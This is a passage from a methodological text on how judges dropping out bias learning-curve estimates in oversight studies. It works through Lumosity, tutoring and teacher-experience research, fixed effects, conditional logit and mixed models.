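Steyvers and Benjamin had far more data on people who quit. It came from Lumosity, an online platform that sells short "brain-training" games and lets users decide when to play and when to stop. The records covered about 54 million plays between December 2012 and October 2017. The researchers removed plays with no recorded data and users active in the last 100 days, who might not have quit. This left 163,160 users and about 22 million plays.

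The data covered three games. In Lost in Migration, users give the direction of a bird and ignore the birds around it. In Ebb and Flow, they switch between two rules depending on the colour of some leaves. In Memory Match, they decide whether a card matches the one shown two cards earlier. A play lasts 45 or 60 seconds. The researchers scored each play by the number of correct responses, so the score depends on both speed and accuracy.

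The study compared users who left early with users who kept going. In the first two games, early leavers quit after 30 to 50 plays and persistent users played at least 100 times. In Memory Match, which people played less, early leavers quit after 15 to 25 plays and persistent users played at least 60 times. It compared early leavers' and persistent users' scores on their first three plays and on three plays shortly before the early leavers began to quit. The average scores for two age groups were as follows.

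| Game and age group | First plays: early leavers | First plays: persistent users | Later plays: early leavers | Later plays: persistent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Migration, 61–70 | 33.2 | 37.0 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| Ebb and Flow, 61–70 | 37.5 | 38.2 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| Memory Match, 61–70 | 33.6 | 37.2 | 37.7 | 43.6 |
| Lost in Migration, 21–30 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| Ebb and Flow, 21–30 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 75.3 | 73.3 |
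| Memory Match, 21–30 | 51.2 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 65.4 |

In their first three plays, people in their sixties who later quit already scored lower than those who stayed. In Lost in Migration, the gap then narrowed from 3.8 points to 1.7, so the leavers were catching up. In Ebb and Flow, the two groups began almost level and the gap grew from 0.7 points to 3.0, as would happen if slow learners were the ones quitting. In Memory Match, the leavers started behind and fell further behind. Some plays had missing records, so the users compared at the two stages are not exactly the same, and the small differences are less certain.

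Among users in their twenties and thirties, the gaps were smaller, and in Ebb and Flow the early leavers were the better players at both stages. The abstract omits this reversal and reports only that younger adults show no such effect. Selection in the same game therefore raised the learning curve for one age group and lowered it for another.

Steyvers and Benjamin describe the pattern as considerably stronger in users over 50. Their evidence is a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if persistent users and leavers differ than if they don't. The logarithm of this ratio averaged 63.6 for users over 50 and 10.7 for younger ones. But Bayes factors grow with the number of people as well as the size of the gap, and the older groups were much larger. They also rise with a gap in either direction, so the younger users' average includes evidence that leavers were better.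 The score gaps differ less sharply by age. In the first plays of Lost in Migration, persistent users led by 1.6 points among people in their twenties, 3.0 among those in their forties and about 4 in each group over 50.

### Correcting the curves

To estimate how the leavers would have done, Steyvers and Benjamin fitted a learning curve to each user in a random sample of 2,400 people per game and age group. They tried two formulas for the score $y_t$ after $t$ plays:

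$$y_t = u - a e^{-ct} \qquad \text{(exponential)}$$

$$y_t = u - a t^{-c} \qquad \text{(power)}$$

$u$ is the level the user would eventually reach, $a$ determines how much the user can gain, and $c$ determines how quickly. Each user had their own $u$, $a$ and $c$, but the model treated these as draws from a common distribution for that game and age group, which keeps the estimates sensible for users with few plays.

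They then extended each leaver's curve to the plays that person never completed, and averaged the curves again with everyone included. The corrected curves rose less than the originals, showing that dropout had exaggerated the improvement, most clearly for older users and, in Memory Match, for all age groups.

The result depends on how well a short record predicts later plays. To test this, the researchers took 1,134 learning curves with at least 150 plays, fitted the model to only the first 20, 40 or 100, and compared its predictions with the later plays. The exponential formula tended to predict too little improvement. The power formula did clearly better with 40 or 100 plays, but not with 20. Because everyone in the test had played at least 150 times, it shows only that the method can predict later plays for people who stay. The correction also requires it to predict how people who quit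 would have played if they had continued.

Someone who is losing interest may stop trying a few plays before quitting, as Steyvers and Benjamin acknowledge. Extending that person's learning curve would then project the low effort forward and underestimate how well they would have done with normal effort.

### Whether a model of participation is necessary

Steyvers and Benjamin also make the stronger claim that only a model of how people decide to stay or leave can remove this bias. But their own correction models only how people learn, and it assumes that those who left would have continued along the same learning curves.

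Under that assumption, the scores are missing at random. If it holds, researchers can estimate the missing scores with a good enough model of learning, without explaining why judges quit. Otherwise, they also need a model of participation, which they can't confirm from the scores alone because the scores that would test it are missing. Two models of quitting could fit the available data equally well and produce different estimates for the judges who left.

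The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is reasonable advice for a platform where users come and go freely and nobody records why. An oversight researcher often knows more about why judges leave. If she removed them herself, the rule she applied is the model of participation. She can also pay judges enough that few leave.

Kuperwajs and Ma (2022), in *A joint analysis of dropout and learning functions in human decision-making*, study the same problem in an even larger group. They collected 10,874,547 games of four-in-a-row, a harder relative of tic-tac-toe, from 1,234,844 people, or about nine each. More experienced players performed better. Practice may have improved their play, but stronger players may also enjoy the game more and keep playing. Kuperwajs and Ma therefore analyze quitting and learning together instead of inferring learning from average performance.

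On Wikipedia, where a small share of editors does most of the work, selection seems to matter a great deal. Panciera and colleagues (2009), in *Wikipedians are born, not made*, found that these editors stood out from the beginning. Their edits lasted longer before someone removed them, and they appealed more often to the community's norms. However, much of the evidence concerns how active people were, and an editor who is busy from the start may still have much to learn about editing well. In judge studies, too, it is useful to compare the early sessions of those who stayed and those who left before crediting practice with the difference between them.

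### When the best leave first

Some tutoring programs, such as Cognitive Tutor for school mathematics, move their fastest learners on first. After each attempt, Cognitive Tutor estimates the probability that a student knows a given skill. When that probability reaches 95%, it counts the skill as mastered and the student needs no more practice on it.

*Learning Curve Disaggregation By Student Mastery*, a patent application by Ritter, Nixon and colleagues (2015), describes algebra students who had to write an expression that combines two steps, such as converting gallons of petrol into miles and then into kilometres. They were right about 26% of the time on the first attempt and just over 30% on the fifteenth. Over those attempts, the number of students still practising fell from 1,100 to 300, because the software had classified most of the others as knowing the skill. When the inventors drew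 separate curves for students who needed four attempts, five attempts and so on, nearly every curve rose.

They repeated this with 15,414 students and 881 skills. Of the 720 skills that students didn't already know at the start, 375 had pooled curves that showed no learning. The inventors picked 166 of these, mainly skills that at least 75% of students had mastered within 12 attempts according to the software. When they split the students, 117 of the 166 showed learning. That is the roughly 70% that Lee and colleagues also cite, but it is only 31% of the 375.

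Even the 70% may be too high, because grouping students by when they finished can produce a rising curve even when nobody learns. Suppose students answer by tossing a coin, and the software releases each of them after three right answers in a row. The pooled curve correctly stays at 50%. But among students who needed exactly five attempts, half were right on the first, none were right on the second (or they would have finished earlier), and all were right on the last three. Their curve goes from 50% to 0% to 100%. Cognitive Tutor's rule is more complicated but has the same tendency. In the algebra example, every student who finished in four attempts got the fourth one right.

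The students in that example probably did learn something, although the split curves are a poor guide to how much. If students had differed in ability and nobody had improved, releasing the most able would have lowered the pooled curve. Instead, it rose slightly while almost three quarters of the students left.

Goutte, Durand and Léger (2018), in *On the Learning Curve Attrition Bias in Additive Factor Modeling*, keep the students together and fill in the missing answers. They use the *additive factor model*, which predicts the probability $p$ that student $i$ gets skill $k$ right after $t$ earlier attempts:

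$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_i + \beta_k + \gamma_k t$$

The student's general ability is $\theta_i$, the easiness of the skill is $\beta_k$, and $\gamma_k$ is how much each attempt helps. Their curve combines real answers with the model's predictions, so that students who have left still count towards the average. They checked the method on simulated data and then tried it on real datasets. Its weakness is that it uses the same $\gamma_k$ for every student. If the students who leave early are the fastest learners, the model will underestimate their learning rate, and the corrected curve will still be too flat.

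Software doesn't always release students according to its own rule, either. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, examined logs from a large trial of the same program's Algebra I course and found that students frequently moved on from a section without showing mastery. An oversight project that says it promotes its best judges may be just as inconsistent, for instance if a manager needs people for other work. The composition effect would then be weaker than if the project followed its rule.

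### Predicting the direction of the bias

A researcher with the full data can calculate the composition effect. Readers of a published study often have only the averages, so they have to guess the effect's sign from the study's description of how judges left.

The direction of the distortion is fairly safe to guess when a rule decided who left and people followed it. Removing low scorers raises the pooled curve, and promoting high scorers out of the pool lowers it. A visible pass mark probably raises the curve too, because people below the mark give up, although some of them will have scored low only through bad luck. Losses from a technical fault should not shift the curve on average, but they can still shift it in a small pool.

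Voluntary quitting is much less predictable. If judges can see their scores and nobody else is competing for their time, weaker judges will probably leave first, as older Lumosity users did. But the younger users of Ebb and Flow show that this prediction can easily be wrong. In a contractor pool, discouraged judges may quit while the best ones move to better-paid projects, and the sign of the bias then depends on which loss has the larger effect. The two effects may even cancel, in which case the pooled curve would be accurate even though the group had lost both its strongest and its weakest members.

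It is even harder to tell whether a study overestimates or underestimates what all recruits would have learned, because that depends on how fast the leavers would have improved, and their level of performance is a poor guide to this. In Lost in Migration, early leavers in their sixties scored lower than persistent users but gained about 12 points by their thirtieth play, compared with about 10 for those who stayed. Yet the power curves fitted for users aged 61 to 80 suggest that by then the leavers were improving slightly more slowly, so the two measures support opposite conclusions about which group learned faster.

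## Judge fixed effects: what they remove and what they leave

When stayers and leavers differ mainly in how good they were at the start, a researcher can remove that difference by comparing each judge only with themselves. This is usually done by giving each judge a *fixed effect*, a separate intercept in a regression of accuracy on session number, so that the trend comes only from changes within judges. Economists use the same method to study teachers and job seekers, and some have identified where it fails.

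### Subtracting each judge's mean

The model for judge $i$ in session $t$ is

$$a_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta t + \gamma' x_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the judge's stable skill and $\beta$ is the gain per session. The terms in $x_{it}$ describe the questions and the conditions, such as whether the judge saw a debate or a consultancy, and $\gamma$ contains their coefficients. The error $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else that made the judge do better or worse than usual in that session, including luck.

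Averaging the equation over the $T_i$ sessions that a judge attended, and subtracting the average from each session, gives

$$a_{it} - \bar a_i = \beta\,(t - \bar t_i) + \gamma'(x_{it} - \bar x_i) + (\varepsilon_{it} - \bar\varepsilon_i)$$

The intercept $\alpha_i$ has disappeared because it is the same in every session. For example, one judge might score 60%, 64% and 65% while another scores 80%, 84% and 85%. Both deviate from their own means by −3, +1 and +2 points, so each has a slope of 2.5 points a session. The 20-point gap between them does not affect the estimate.

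Judge fixed effects solve both of the earlier problems with strong and weak judges. The fixed-effects estimate is zero in the study where nobody learned, and 3 points a session in the study where everyone gained that much.

The question terms can separate difficulty from learning only if different judges answer the same questions at different session numbers. If every judge answers the third batch of questions in session 3, and likewise for the other batches, then batch and session number are the same variable.

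The estimate is unbiased if

$$E(\varepsilon_{it} \mid \alpha_i, x_i, T_i) = 0$$

for every session the judge attended, where $x_i$ covers all of that judge's questions and conditions. Staying can depend on a judge's skill in any way at all, but the number of sessions a judge attends must be unrelated to how lucky or unlucky the judge was in any of them. Zuchuat (2025), in *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search*, derives much the same condition for people looking for work: once each person's mean has been subtracted, the expected error must not depend on how early or late in that person's record an observation falls.

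### Why long records dominate

The model also assumes that every judge improves at the same rate. If they don't, $\hat\beta$ is a weighted average of the judges' own slopes, and the weights are very unequal. Leaving out the question and condition terms,

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i}(t-\bar t_i)^2 = \frac{T_i(T_i^2-1)}{12}$$

where $b_i$ is the slope of a line through judge $i$'s own scores. The weight grows roughly with the cube of the number of sessions.

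| Sessions attended | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 82.5 |

Suppose 20 judges attend ten sessions and gain 1 point in each, while 80 judges attend three sessions and gain nothing. The long-serving judges have a total weight of 20 × 82.5 = 1,650 and the others have 80 × 2 = 160, so the estimate is 1,650/1,810, or 0.91 points a session. The mean slope across all 100 judges is 0.20. Taking 0.91 as the typical rate of learning would therefore overstate it by a factor of more than four, even though the scores have no noise and no judge left because of luck.

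The weights make good statistical sense because a slope from ten sessions is much more precise than a slope from three. If every judge learned at the same rate, this weighting would make the best use of the data. Averaging the hundred slopes equally would estimate the right quantity for the average judge, but with more noise. With 24 questions per session and an accuracy of about 80%, that average would have a standard error of about 0.5 points a session, compared with 0.2 for the fixed-effects estimate. The researcher has to choose between a fairly precise estimate that mostly reflects long-serving judges and an imprecise one that covers everyone who attended at least twice.

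Replacing the straight line with a separate term for each session doesn't fix this. In the same example, the estimated curve rises by 0.2 points a session until session 3, jumps by 1.8 points between sessions 3 and 4, and then rises by 1 point a session. No judge made that jump, which appears because the regression has to connect the early sessions, where slow and fast learners share one trend, to the later ones, where only fast learners remain.

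Judges who attend only one session get no weight under either version, because both compare each judge only with themselves. Collecting more data on other judges doesn't change this. If many recruits quit after session 1, a fixed-effects estimate doesn't directly measure how much practice would have helped them.

### When luck decides who stays

Suppose every judge is truly 70% accurate, nobody learns, and each session has ten questions. After session 1, the project keeps only the judges who got at least seven right.

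About 65% of the judges pass. They averaged 78.6% in session 1 because the rule selects the lucky ones, but their true accuracy is still 70%, so they can expect to score 70% in session 2. The judges who failed averaged 54.0% and have no second session, so they get no weight in the fixed-effects estimate. That estimate is therefore a decline of 8.6 points, although no judge got worse. The pooled curve correctly stays at 70%.

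The estimate remains biased with judge fixed effects because the intercept removes only the stable part of a judge's score. The judges who stayed had positive errors in session 1 on average, which violates the condition for an unbiased estimate. Recruiting more judges would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. A mixed model can handle this case because it also uses the scores of the judges who did not stay.

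More sessions help. If the project applies the rule only once and the remaining judges attend ten sessions in total, the false decline shrinks to about 0.5 points a session, because one lucky session has less influence on a long record. A researcher can also avoid it easily by dropping session 1 and estimating the trend from sessions 2 to 10, which played no part in deciding who stayed. If the project applies the rule after every session, there is no similar run of sessions unaffected by selection. With three sessions, and the rule applied after each of the first two, the false decline is about 6.7 points a session.

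The apparent change reverses sign if the judges who got seven or more right in session 1 are promoted to other work. Those who remain averaged 54.0% in session 1 and can expect 70% in session 2, which looks like a gain of 16 points.

Real projects rarely use a rule this crude, but in many of them luck partly determines which judges stay. Khan and colleagues chose which workers to keep partly by how often each agreed with the others, a measure that is noisy when it is based on few judgments. A fixed-effects analysis that included the judgments used for that choice would probably understate any later learning.

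Zuchuat found the same kind of error in studies of unemployment, where people leave the sample as soon as they find a job. In the simplest version, the outcome is whether a person leaves in a given period, so the record of anyone who finds work is a string of zeros ending in a one, which always slopes upward. In simulations with 1,000 people over up to 15 periods, fixed effects gave a rising trend whether the true chance of leaving was falling, constant or rising. An oversight project that dismissed judges at their first mistake would produce the opposite pattern. Each dismissed judge's record would be right answers followed by one wrong one, so any judge dismissed later than the first question would seem to have got worse.

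A second simulation followed 500 job seekers who sent applications, received some callbacks for interviews, and left the sample when an interview led to an offer. Fixed effects estimated the trend in applications well, because sending more applications was only weakly tied to leaving in the same month. The estimated trend in callbacks, which lead directly to job offers, was far too high. A judge's accuracy is like callbacks if the project uses it to decide who stays, and more like applications if judges leave because of exams or a new job.

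Zuchuat recommends measuring what makes people different and including it in the regression in place of fixed effects. This mostly worked in the simulations, since the researcher could observe each person's type exactly. In an oversight study, the closest equivalent would be a long skills test before session 1. The test would be a noisy measure of skill, so some of the original difference between stayers and leavers would remain.

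Czarnowske and Stammann (2026), in *Inference for Fixed Effects Estimators when Panels are Unbalanced*, show that fixed effects estimates are biased when the chance of being observed depends on past outcomes, even if nothing else in the model depends on them. They propose a correction that doesn't require a model of why people leave. When they reanalysed a study of banking crises, the correction changed the size of the estimates appreciably but not the qualitative conclusions.

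Two of the theory's conditions are hard to meet in an oversight study. It requires large numbers of both people and periods, and five sessions are too few. It also assumes that selection does not depend on shocks in the current period. A judge who is dismissed after a bad session meets this condition, since the bad score is on record. But a judge who gets confused halfway through a session and closes the browser may not meet it if the researcher discards the unfinished session, because the score that explains the departure is then missing.

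### Leaving because of slow progress

Fixed effects remove differences in level between judges, but not the bias that arises when judges leave because of their rate of improvement. Development Impact's *Econometrics Sandbox*, a World Bank blog post, illustrates this with a simulated two-period experiment that loses 10% of its control group and 40% of its treatment group. When the people who left the treatment group differed only in having higher scores, comparing group averages underestimated the treatment's effect, while comparing each person's scores across the two periods estimated it correctly. When the leavers would have improved faster than the rest, both methods underestimated the effect.

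The post responded to a common suggestion from reviewers that researchers analyze only the people who attended every session. In the simulations, this restriction removed the bias when judges had different levels, but it can also make bias worse. In the ten-question example, for instance, the full data give a correct flat curve, while the data from judges who attended both sessions give a false decline.

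Researchers can't observe how fast leavers would have improved had they stayed, but they can check how fast leavers were improving before they left. Papay and Kraft (2014), in *Productivity Returns to Experience in the Teacher Labor Market*, did this using nine years of records on more than 3,500 teachers in a large American school district. They measured teachers' performance by how much their students' test scores improved, in standard deviations of those scores, and compared teachers who left with equally experienced teachers who stayed.

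In mathematics, the leavers' performance had changed by 0.026 standard deviations less than the stayers' over the most recent year. Because a teacher who is ill or has already decided to leave may have an unusually bad final year, Papay and Kraft also looked at the change one year earlier. That gap was 0.014 standard deviations in mathematics and slightly in the leavers' favour in reading, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that leavers and stayers were on similar long-term paths.

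The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In most of the paper's estimates, teachers gain about 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics over their first five years, or about 0.016 a year. A gap of 0.014 would mean leavers gained almost nothing, and with a standard error of 0.017 the data can't rule out an even larger gap. The test also excludes the teachers who matter most, the 26% of first-year teachers who leave the district each year, because they have no earlier change to measure.

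A judge study faces the same limits on a smaller scale. A judge must complete at least two sessions before leaving for any change to be measured, and at least three if a bad final session is to be set aside. In a five-session study where most departures come early, few leavers will have completed enough sessions. The check is still worth making, because a clear difference between leavers and stayers would suggest that the estimate applies only to people like those who stayed.

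### Session number and the calendar

In a study where every judge starts in the first wave and attends every wave, a judge's session number always equals the wave number. If accuracy rises by 3 points a wave, judges may be learning, but the questions could just as well be getting easier, or the researchers may have switched to a debater model whose lies are easier to spot. Judge fixed effects can't separate these explanations, because any change that affects everyone in wave 3 affects each judge in session 3.

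Staggered entry doesn't fully solve the problem if the analysis uses judge fixed effects. Let $s$ be the session number, $w$ the wave, and $c_i$ the number of waves before judge $i$ joined, so that $s = w - c_i$ as long as the judge never misses one. If practice adds $\beta$ points a session and the calendar adds $\delta$ points a wave, then for any number $\kappa$,

$$\alpha_i + \beta s + \delta w = (\alpha_i + \kappa c_i) + (\beta + \kappa)\,s + (\delta - \kappa)\,w$$

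A researcher can add any amount to the learning rate, subtract the same amount from the calendar trend and adjust the judges' intercepts to compensate, and the model will still predict exactly the same scores.

For example, suppose judges who join in different waves all score 70% in their first session and gain 3 points a session after that. One explanation is that they learn 3 points a session. Another is that nobody learns, but with each wave the questions get 3 points easier and the new judges are 3 points weaker than the last group. Although the second explanation may seem contrived, ruling it out requires an assumption about the new judges that fixed effects were supposed to make unnecessary.

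Researchers who study teachers have worked on this problem for two decades, because most teachers gain one year of experience with every calendar year. In *The Impact of Individual Teachers on Student Achievement* (2004), Rockoff analysed almost 300 teachers and about 10,000 students in two New Jersey districts. He assumed that teachers stop improving after ten years of experience, so he could attribute any later change in their results to the calendar year and subtract it from other teachers' results.

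With this method, Rockoff estimated that ten years of experience raised students' vocabulary scores by about 0.15 standard deviations and reading comprehension scores by about 0.18. But the estimated curve for reading comprehension was still rising almost linearly at the ten-year cut-off. Rockoff warned that if teachers kept improving after ten years, his method would count their progress as part of the calendar trend and understate the effect of experience.

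Papay and Kraft compared four methods of avoiding the problem, including Rockoff's. They simulated careers with known gains, using the real pattern of experience and turnover in their district, and then violated each method's assumption.

| Method | Main assumption | Error in the 30-year gain when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off (Rockoff) | Teachers stop improving after 10 years | Up to 39% too low |
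| Experience bands (Harris and Sass) | Teachers don't improve within a band, such as years 5 to 9 | Up to 68% too low |
| Career breaks (Wiswall) | Teachers who leave and return are typical, and perform normally around the break | From 50% too low to 59% too high |
| Two-stage (Papay and Kraft) | New teachers are equally good every year | Up to 43% too low |

Small violations of the methods' assumptions were enough to produce these errors. The error for the two-stage method came from a correlation of only 0.05 between a teacher's starting quality and the calendar year. The errors for career breaks came from a dip in performance of 0.025 standard deviations in the year before or after a break. The figures don't rank the methods, because they depend on how far Papay and Kraft chose to violate each assumption.

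All four methods have a counterpart in judge studies. A researcher might assume that judges stop improving after eight sessions, or that they don't improve between sessions 5 and 8. When judges miss a wave and come back, their session number lags behind the calendar, which can separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time, but these judges may be rusty when they return. In Papay and Kraft's district, only about 2% of teachers had a true break, so the method relied on a small and possibly unusual group.

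The two-stage method first estimates the calendar trend without fixed effects, by comparing people with equal experience in different years. It then subtracts that trend and estimates learning with fixed effects. For judges, the first stage compares the first-session scores of successive intakes, which works if each intake is as good as the last. If a project tightens its entry test in the third month, later recruits score higher. The first stage counts this increase as part of the calendar trend, as if the questions had become easier, and subtracting it makes the estimate of learning too low.

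Researchers can test some of these assumptions. Papay and Kraft moved Rockoff's cut-off from ten years to 15 and then 20. If teachers stopped improving after ten years, the results should have stayed about the same, but they changed substantially. In mathematics, three of the four methods gave estimates of 0.033 to 0.051 standard deviations for the gain between years 5 and 15, in addition to the roughly 0.08 from the first five years.

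A brief from the Fordham Institute (2025) concludes that teachers keep improving well into their second decade, though more slowly than at first. Many people had believed otherwise. In 2009, Bill Gates said that a teacher's quality does not change after three years. Researchers who want to know when judges stop improving should be especially careful with methods that assume a plateau, since their estimates will leave out any improvement after that point.

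*Measuring Returns to Experience Using Supervisor Ratings of Observed Performance* (Bell, James and colleagues, 2023) uses experienced teachers as an explicit comparison group. It examines ratings that classroom observers gave teachers in Tennessee and Washington, DC. For each pair of consecutive years, the researchers subtracted the average change among teachers with at least nine years of experience from the average change among newer ones. The veterans' ratings showed the effect of a new scoring guide that Washington introduced in 2017, so the researchers could remove that effect from the newer teachers' gains.

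An oversight project that changes its debater model could do the same. Suppose newer judges improve from 70% to 74% when the model changes, while veterans fall from 80% to 77%. If the veterans had stopped learning, the new model lowered scores by 3 points and the newer judges gained 7 from learning. If the veterans were still gaining 1 point a wave, the new model lowered scores by 4 points and the newer judges gained 8 from learning.

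Bell and colleagues must also assume that the link between true performance and ratings is the same for new and experienced teachers. The equivalent assumption for judges is that the new model affects new and experienced judges equally, which could easily be false. Veterans may have learned to catch one model's tricks, and a different model could make that knowledge useless while hardly affecting beginners. The comparison would then overstate how much the beginners had learned.

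### Right and wrong answers

So far accuracy has been a percentage for each session. A researcher who has the individual answers may prefer a logit model, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1:

$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = \alpha_i + \beta t$$

Subtracting means no longer removes the intercepts, because the model isn't linear in them. Estimating an intercept for every judge along with $\beta$ gives biased results when each judge has few answers. As *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2022) explains, each intercept estimate depends on only one person's data, so its error doesn't shrink as more people join the study, and that error biases the estimate of the common coefficient. This is the *incidental parameter problem*, which Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott identified in 1948.

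An extreme case shows how large the bias can be. A hundred judges answer one question in each of two sessions, and practice raises everyone's accuracy from 60% to 70%. The odds of a right answer rise from 1.5 to 2.33, an odds ratio of 1.56. On average, 42 judges are right both times, 12 are wrong both times, 28 go from wrong to right, and 18 go from right to wrong.

*Conditional logit* avoids estimating the intercepts by comparing only sequences with the same number of right answers. For a judge with exactly one right answer in two sessions, the probability that it came second is

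$$P(\text{wrong, then right} \mid \text{one right}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{1+e^{\beta}}$$

The intercept cancels because it changes the probability of both orders by the same factor. In the example, the estimated odds ratio is 28/18, or 1.56, which is correct.

Ordinary fixed-effects logit gives an odds ratio of 1.56 squared, or 2.42. For a judge with one right and one wrong answer, the best-fitting intercept puts the two probabilities equally far above and below 50%. The log-odds of a right answer in session 2 are then only $\beta/2$, so the estimate of $\beta$ has to be twice as large to fit the 28 judges who improved. A researcher would conclude that practice raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 78% instead of 70%.

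The bias is much smaller in most judge studies, because a session contains many questions. It is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers per judge, so with two sessions of 24 questions it should be about 2% of the coefficient. A few judges with few answers need not increase it much. According to *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017), the bias depends on the average number of observations per person, provided that dropout is random once the model's other variables are taken into account.

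Conditional logit can have problems with long records when the model also includes terms for each period. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016) notes this limitation and introduces two Stata commands that give bias-corrected estimates for data with moderately many people and periods. *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (2025) extends the conditional approach to let each person have their own time trend, which would suit judges who learn at different speeds.

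Conditional logit drops judges who are always right or always wrong, because only one sequence of answers fits their total score. With two sessions of five questions each, about 35% of judges who are 90% accurate will get everything right. Dropping them does not bias the estimated odds ratio if all judges share the same $\beta$, since their answers contain no information about its size. But it does make the average gain in accuracy harder to work out, because that gain depends on how many judges there are at each accuracy level, which conditional logit doesn't estimate. For example, an odds ratio of 1.56 raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but from 90% to only 93%.

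Conditional logit also doesn't remove the bias that arises when judges drop out after chance mistakes. If a project dismisses every judge at the first mistake, each usable record (one with both right and wrong answers) ends with its only wrong answer. The model then fits best with an infinitely steep decline in accuracy, even if every judge's true accuracy is constant.

For most oversight studies, a linear model of session accuracy is a reasonable starting point. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) points out that in a linear model, estimating every judge's intercept gives the same slope as conditioning on the intercepts, so their imprecision doesn't affect it. The slope is also in percentage points, and judges with perfect scores count as having gained nothing. However, a straight line fits poorly when judges are close to 100% accuracy,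 because they have little room to improve.

### Standard errors and small pools

Answers from the same judge are still correlated after the model removes the judge's average. A judge who learns faster than the others will tend to have negative errors in early sessions and positive ones later. Treating each answer as independent therefore overstates the precision of the estimates. The usual remedy is to *cluster* the standard errors by judge, which allows any pattern of correlation among one judge's answers and assumes independence only between judges.

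Clustering by teacher can make standard errors much larger. Papay and Kraft compared conventional standard errors with ones from repeatedly resampling teachers, keeping each teacher's observations together. For the cut-off method, the standard error of the gain over the first five years rose from 0.010 to 0.021 in mathematics and from 0.012 to 0.018 in reading. Several later-career gains that looked statistically significant with conventional errors were about two standard errors or less from zero when the larger errors were used.

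The clustered formula works well only with many judges. With about 20, the standard error tends to be too small, because the line is fitted to those few judges' data and the residuals are therefore smaller than the true errors. Unequal records make this worse. Suppose 4 of 21 judges attend ten sessions and 17 attend three. The four long-serving judges get 91% of the weight, and the estimate is about as dependable as one based on five judges with equal records, so reporting the number of judges as 21 would mislead readers.

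One simple safeguard is to refit the model 21 times, leaving out a different judge each time, to see whether the result depends on one person. Another is to calculate a slope for each judge and run an ordinary t-test on the slopes. This test weights judges equally, accounts for correlation within each judge's record and makes the true sample size obvious, but it is imprecise when many records are short.

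A study of this size would have limited precision even if no judge dropped out. If 21 judges with an accuracy of about 80% each answer 24 questions per session over two sessions, chance variation in individual answers alone gives the average change a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points in either direction, so the study would often fail to detect a real gain of 3 or 4 points.

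## Mixed models, weighting and bounds for judges who left

A judge who quits after one session adds nothing to a fixed-effects estimate of learning, but their score is still evidence about how good the original recruits were. Mixed models and weighting both use that score, and both work well when the recorded scores explain who left. A researcher who doubts that the recorded scores explain this can try to model the departures or calculate how much the missing scores could change the estimate.

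### Random intercepts and slopes

A common mixed model for judges is

$$a_{it} = \alpha + u_i + (\beta + v_i)\,t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average gain per session, $u_i$ is how far judge $i$'s level is from the average, and $v_i$ is how far the judge's learning rate is from $\beta$. Fixed effects allow the intercepts to take any values, whereas a mixed model treats $u_i$ and $v_i$ as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one, whose spread the researcher estimates. Each judge's estimated curve then combines the judge's own record with the group average, and depends more on the group when the record is short. For a judge who attended only one session, the estimated learning rate comes almost entirely from other judges' data.

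The coefficient $\beta$ represents the average learning rate of all recruits, but judges with long records can still dominate its estimate. In the earlier pool, 20 judges attend ten sessions and gain 1 point in each, while 80 attend three sessions and gain nothing. If the scores had no noise, a model with random slopes would weight every judge's slope equally and give the true average of 0.20 points. But with 24 questions per session, a slope from three sessions is so imprecise that weighting the slopes by their precision gives about 0.90, hardly better than the 0.91 from fixed effects.

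Many researchers leave out $v_i$ and fit only random intercepts. The estimated trend is then a blend of two comparisons:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{W\hat\beta_{\text{within}} + B\hat\beta_{\text{between}}}{W + B}$$

The within-judge trend compares a judge's later sessions with the same judge's earlier ones. The between-judge trend compares judges whose average session numbers differ. $W$ and $B$ measure how much information each comparison provides. If nobody joins late or misses a session before leaving, a judge who attends $T$ sessions has a mean session number of $(T+1)/2$. The between-judge trend then shows only whether judges who stayed longer scored higher.

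In the study where strong judges score 80%, weak judges score 60% and nobody learns, the judges who attended one, two and three sessions averaged 65%, 68% and 76%. The within-judge trend is zero, and the between-judge trend is about 11 points per session. With 24 questions per session, a random-intercept model gives about 89% of the weight to the within-judge trend and 11% to the between-judge trend, so it estimates a false gain of 1.2 points per session. With 240 questions per session, the false gain falls to 0.2 points, because longer sessions make the within-judge comparison much more precise.

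### Mundlak's device

The economist Yair Mundlak showed in 1978 how to separate the two trends by adding each judge's mean session number, $\bar t_i$, to the model:

$$a_{it} = \alpha + \beta t + \lambda \bar t_i + u_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The estimate of $\beta$ now exactly equals the fixed-effects estimate. *The Basics of the Mundlak and Chamberlain Projections* (Baltagi and Wansbeek, 2025) calls this equality one of the best-known results in the econometrics of repeated observations. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the between-judge trend minus the within-judge trend. In the example, $\beta$ is zero and $\lambda$ is about 11.

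Unlike an ordinary fixed-effects model, this model can include facts about a judge that never change. Schunck (2013), in *Within and between estimates in random-effects models*, recommends this type of model for that reason. An oversight researcher could use it to estimate how contractors differ from crowdworkers, for example, which is impossible when every judge has a separate intercept. Stata's *Correlated random effects models* applies this approach to the wages of 4,699 young women. Time in a job resembles the session number in an oversight study, since people who stay in a job for years may have differed from the others at the start.

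Testing whether $\lambda$ is zero is also an easy way to check whether staying was related to performance, but it needs a fairly large pool. The estimate of $\lambda$ would be nearly four times its standard error with the hundred judges in the example, but only about 1.7 times with 21 judges in the same proportions. With the smaller pool, the usual test would miss the difference more often than not.

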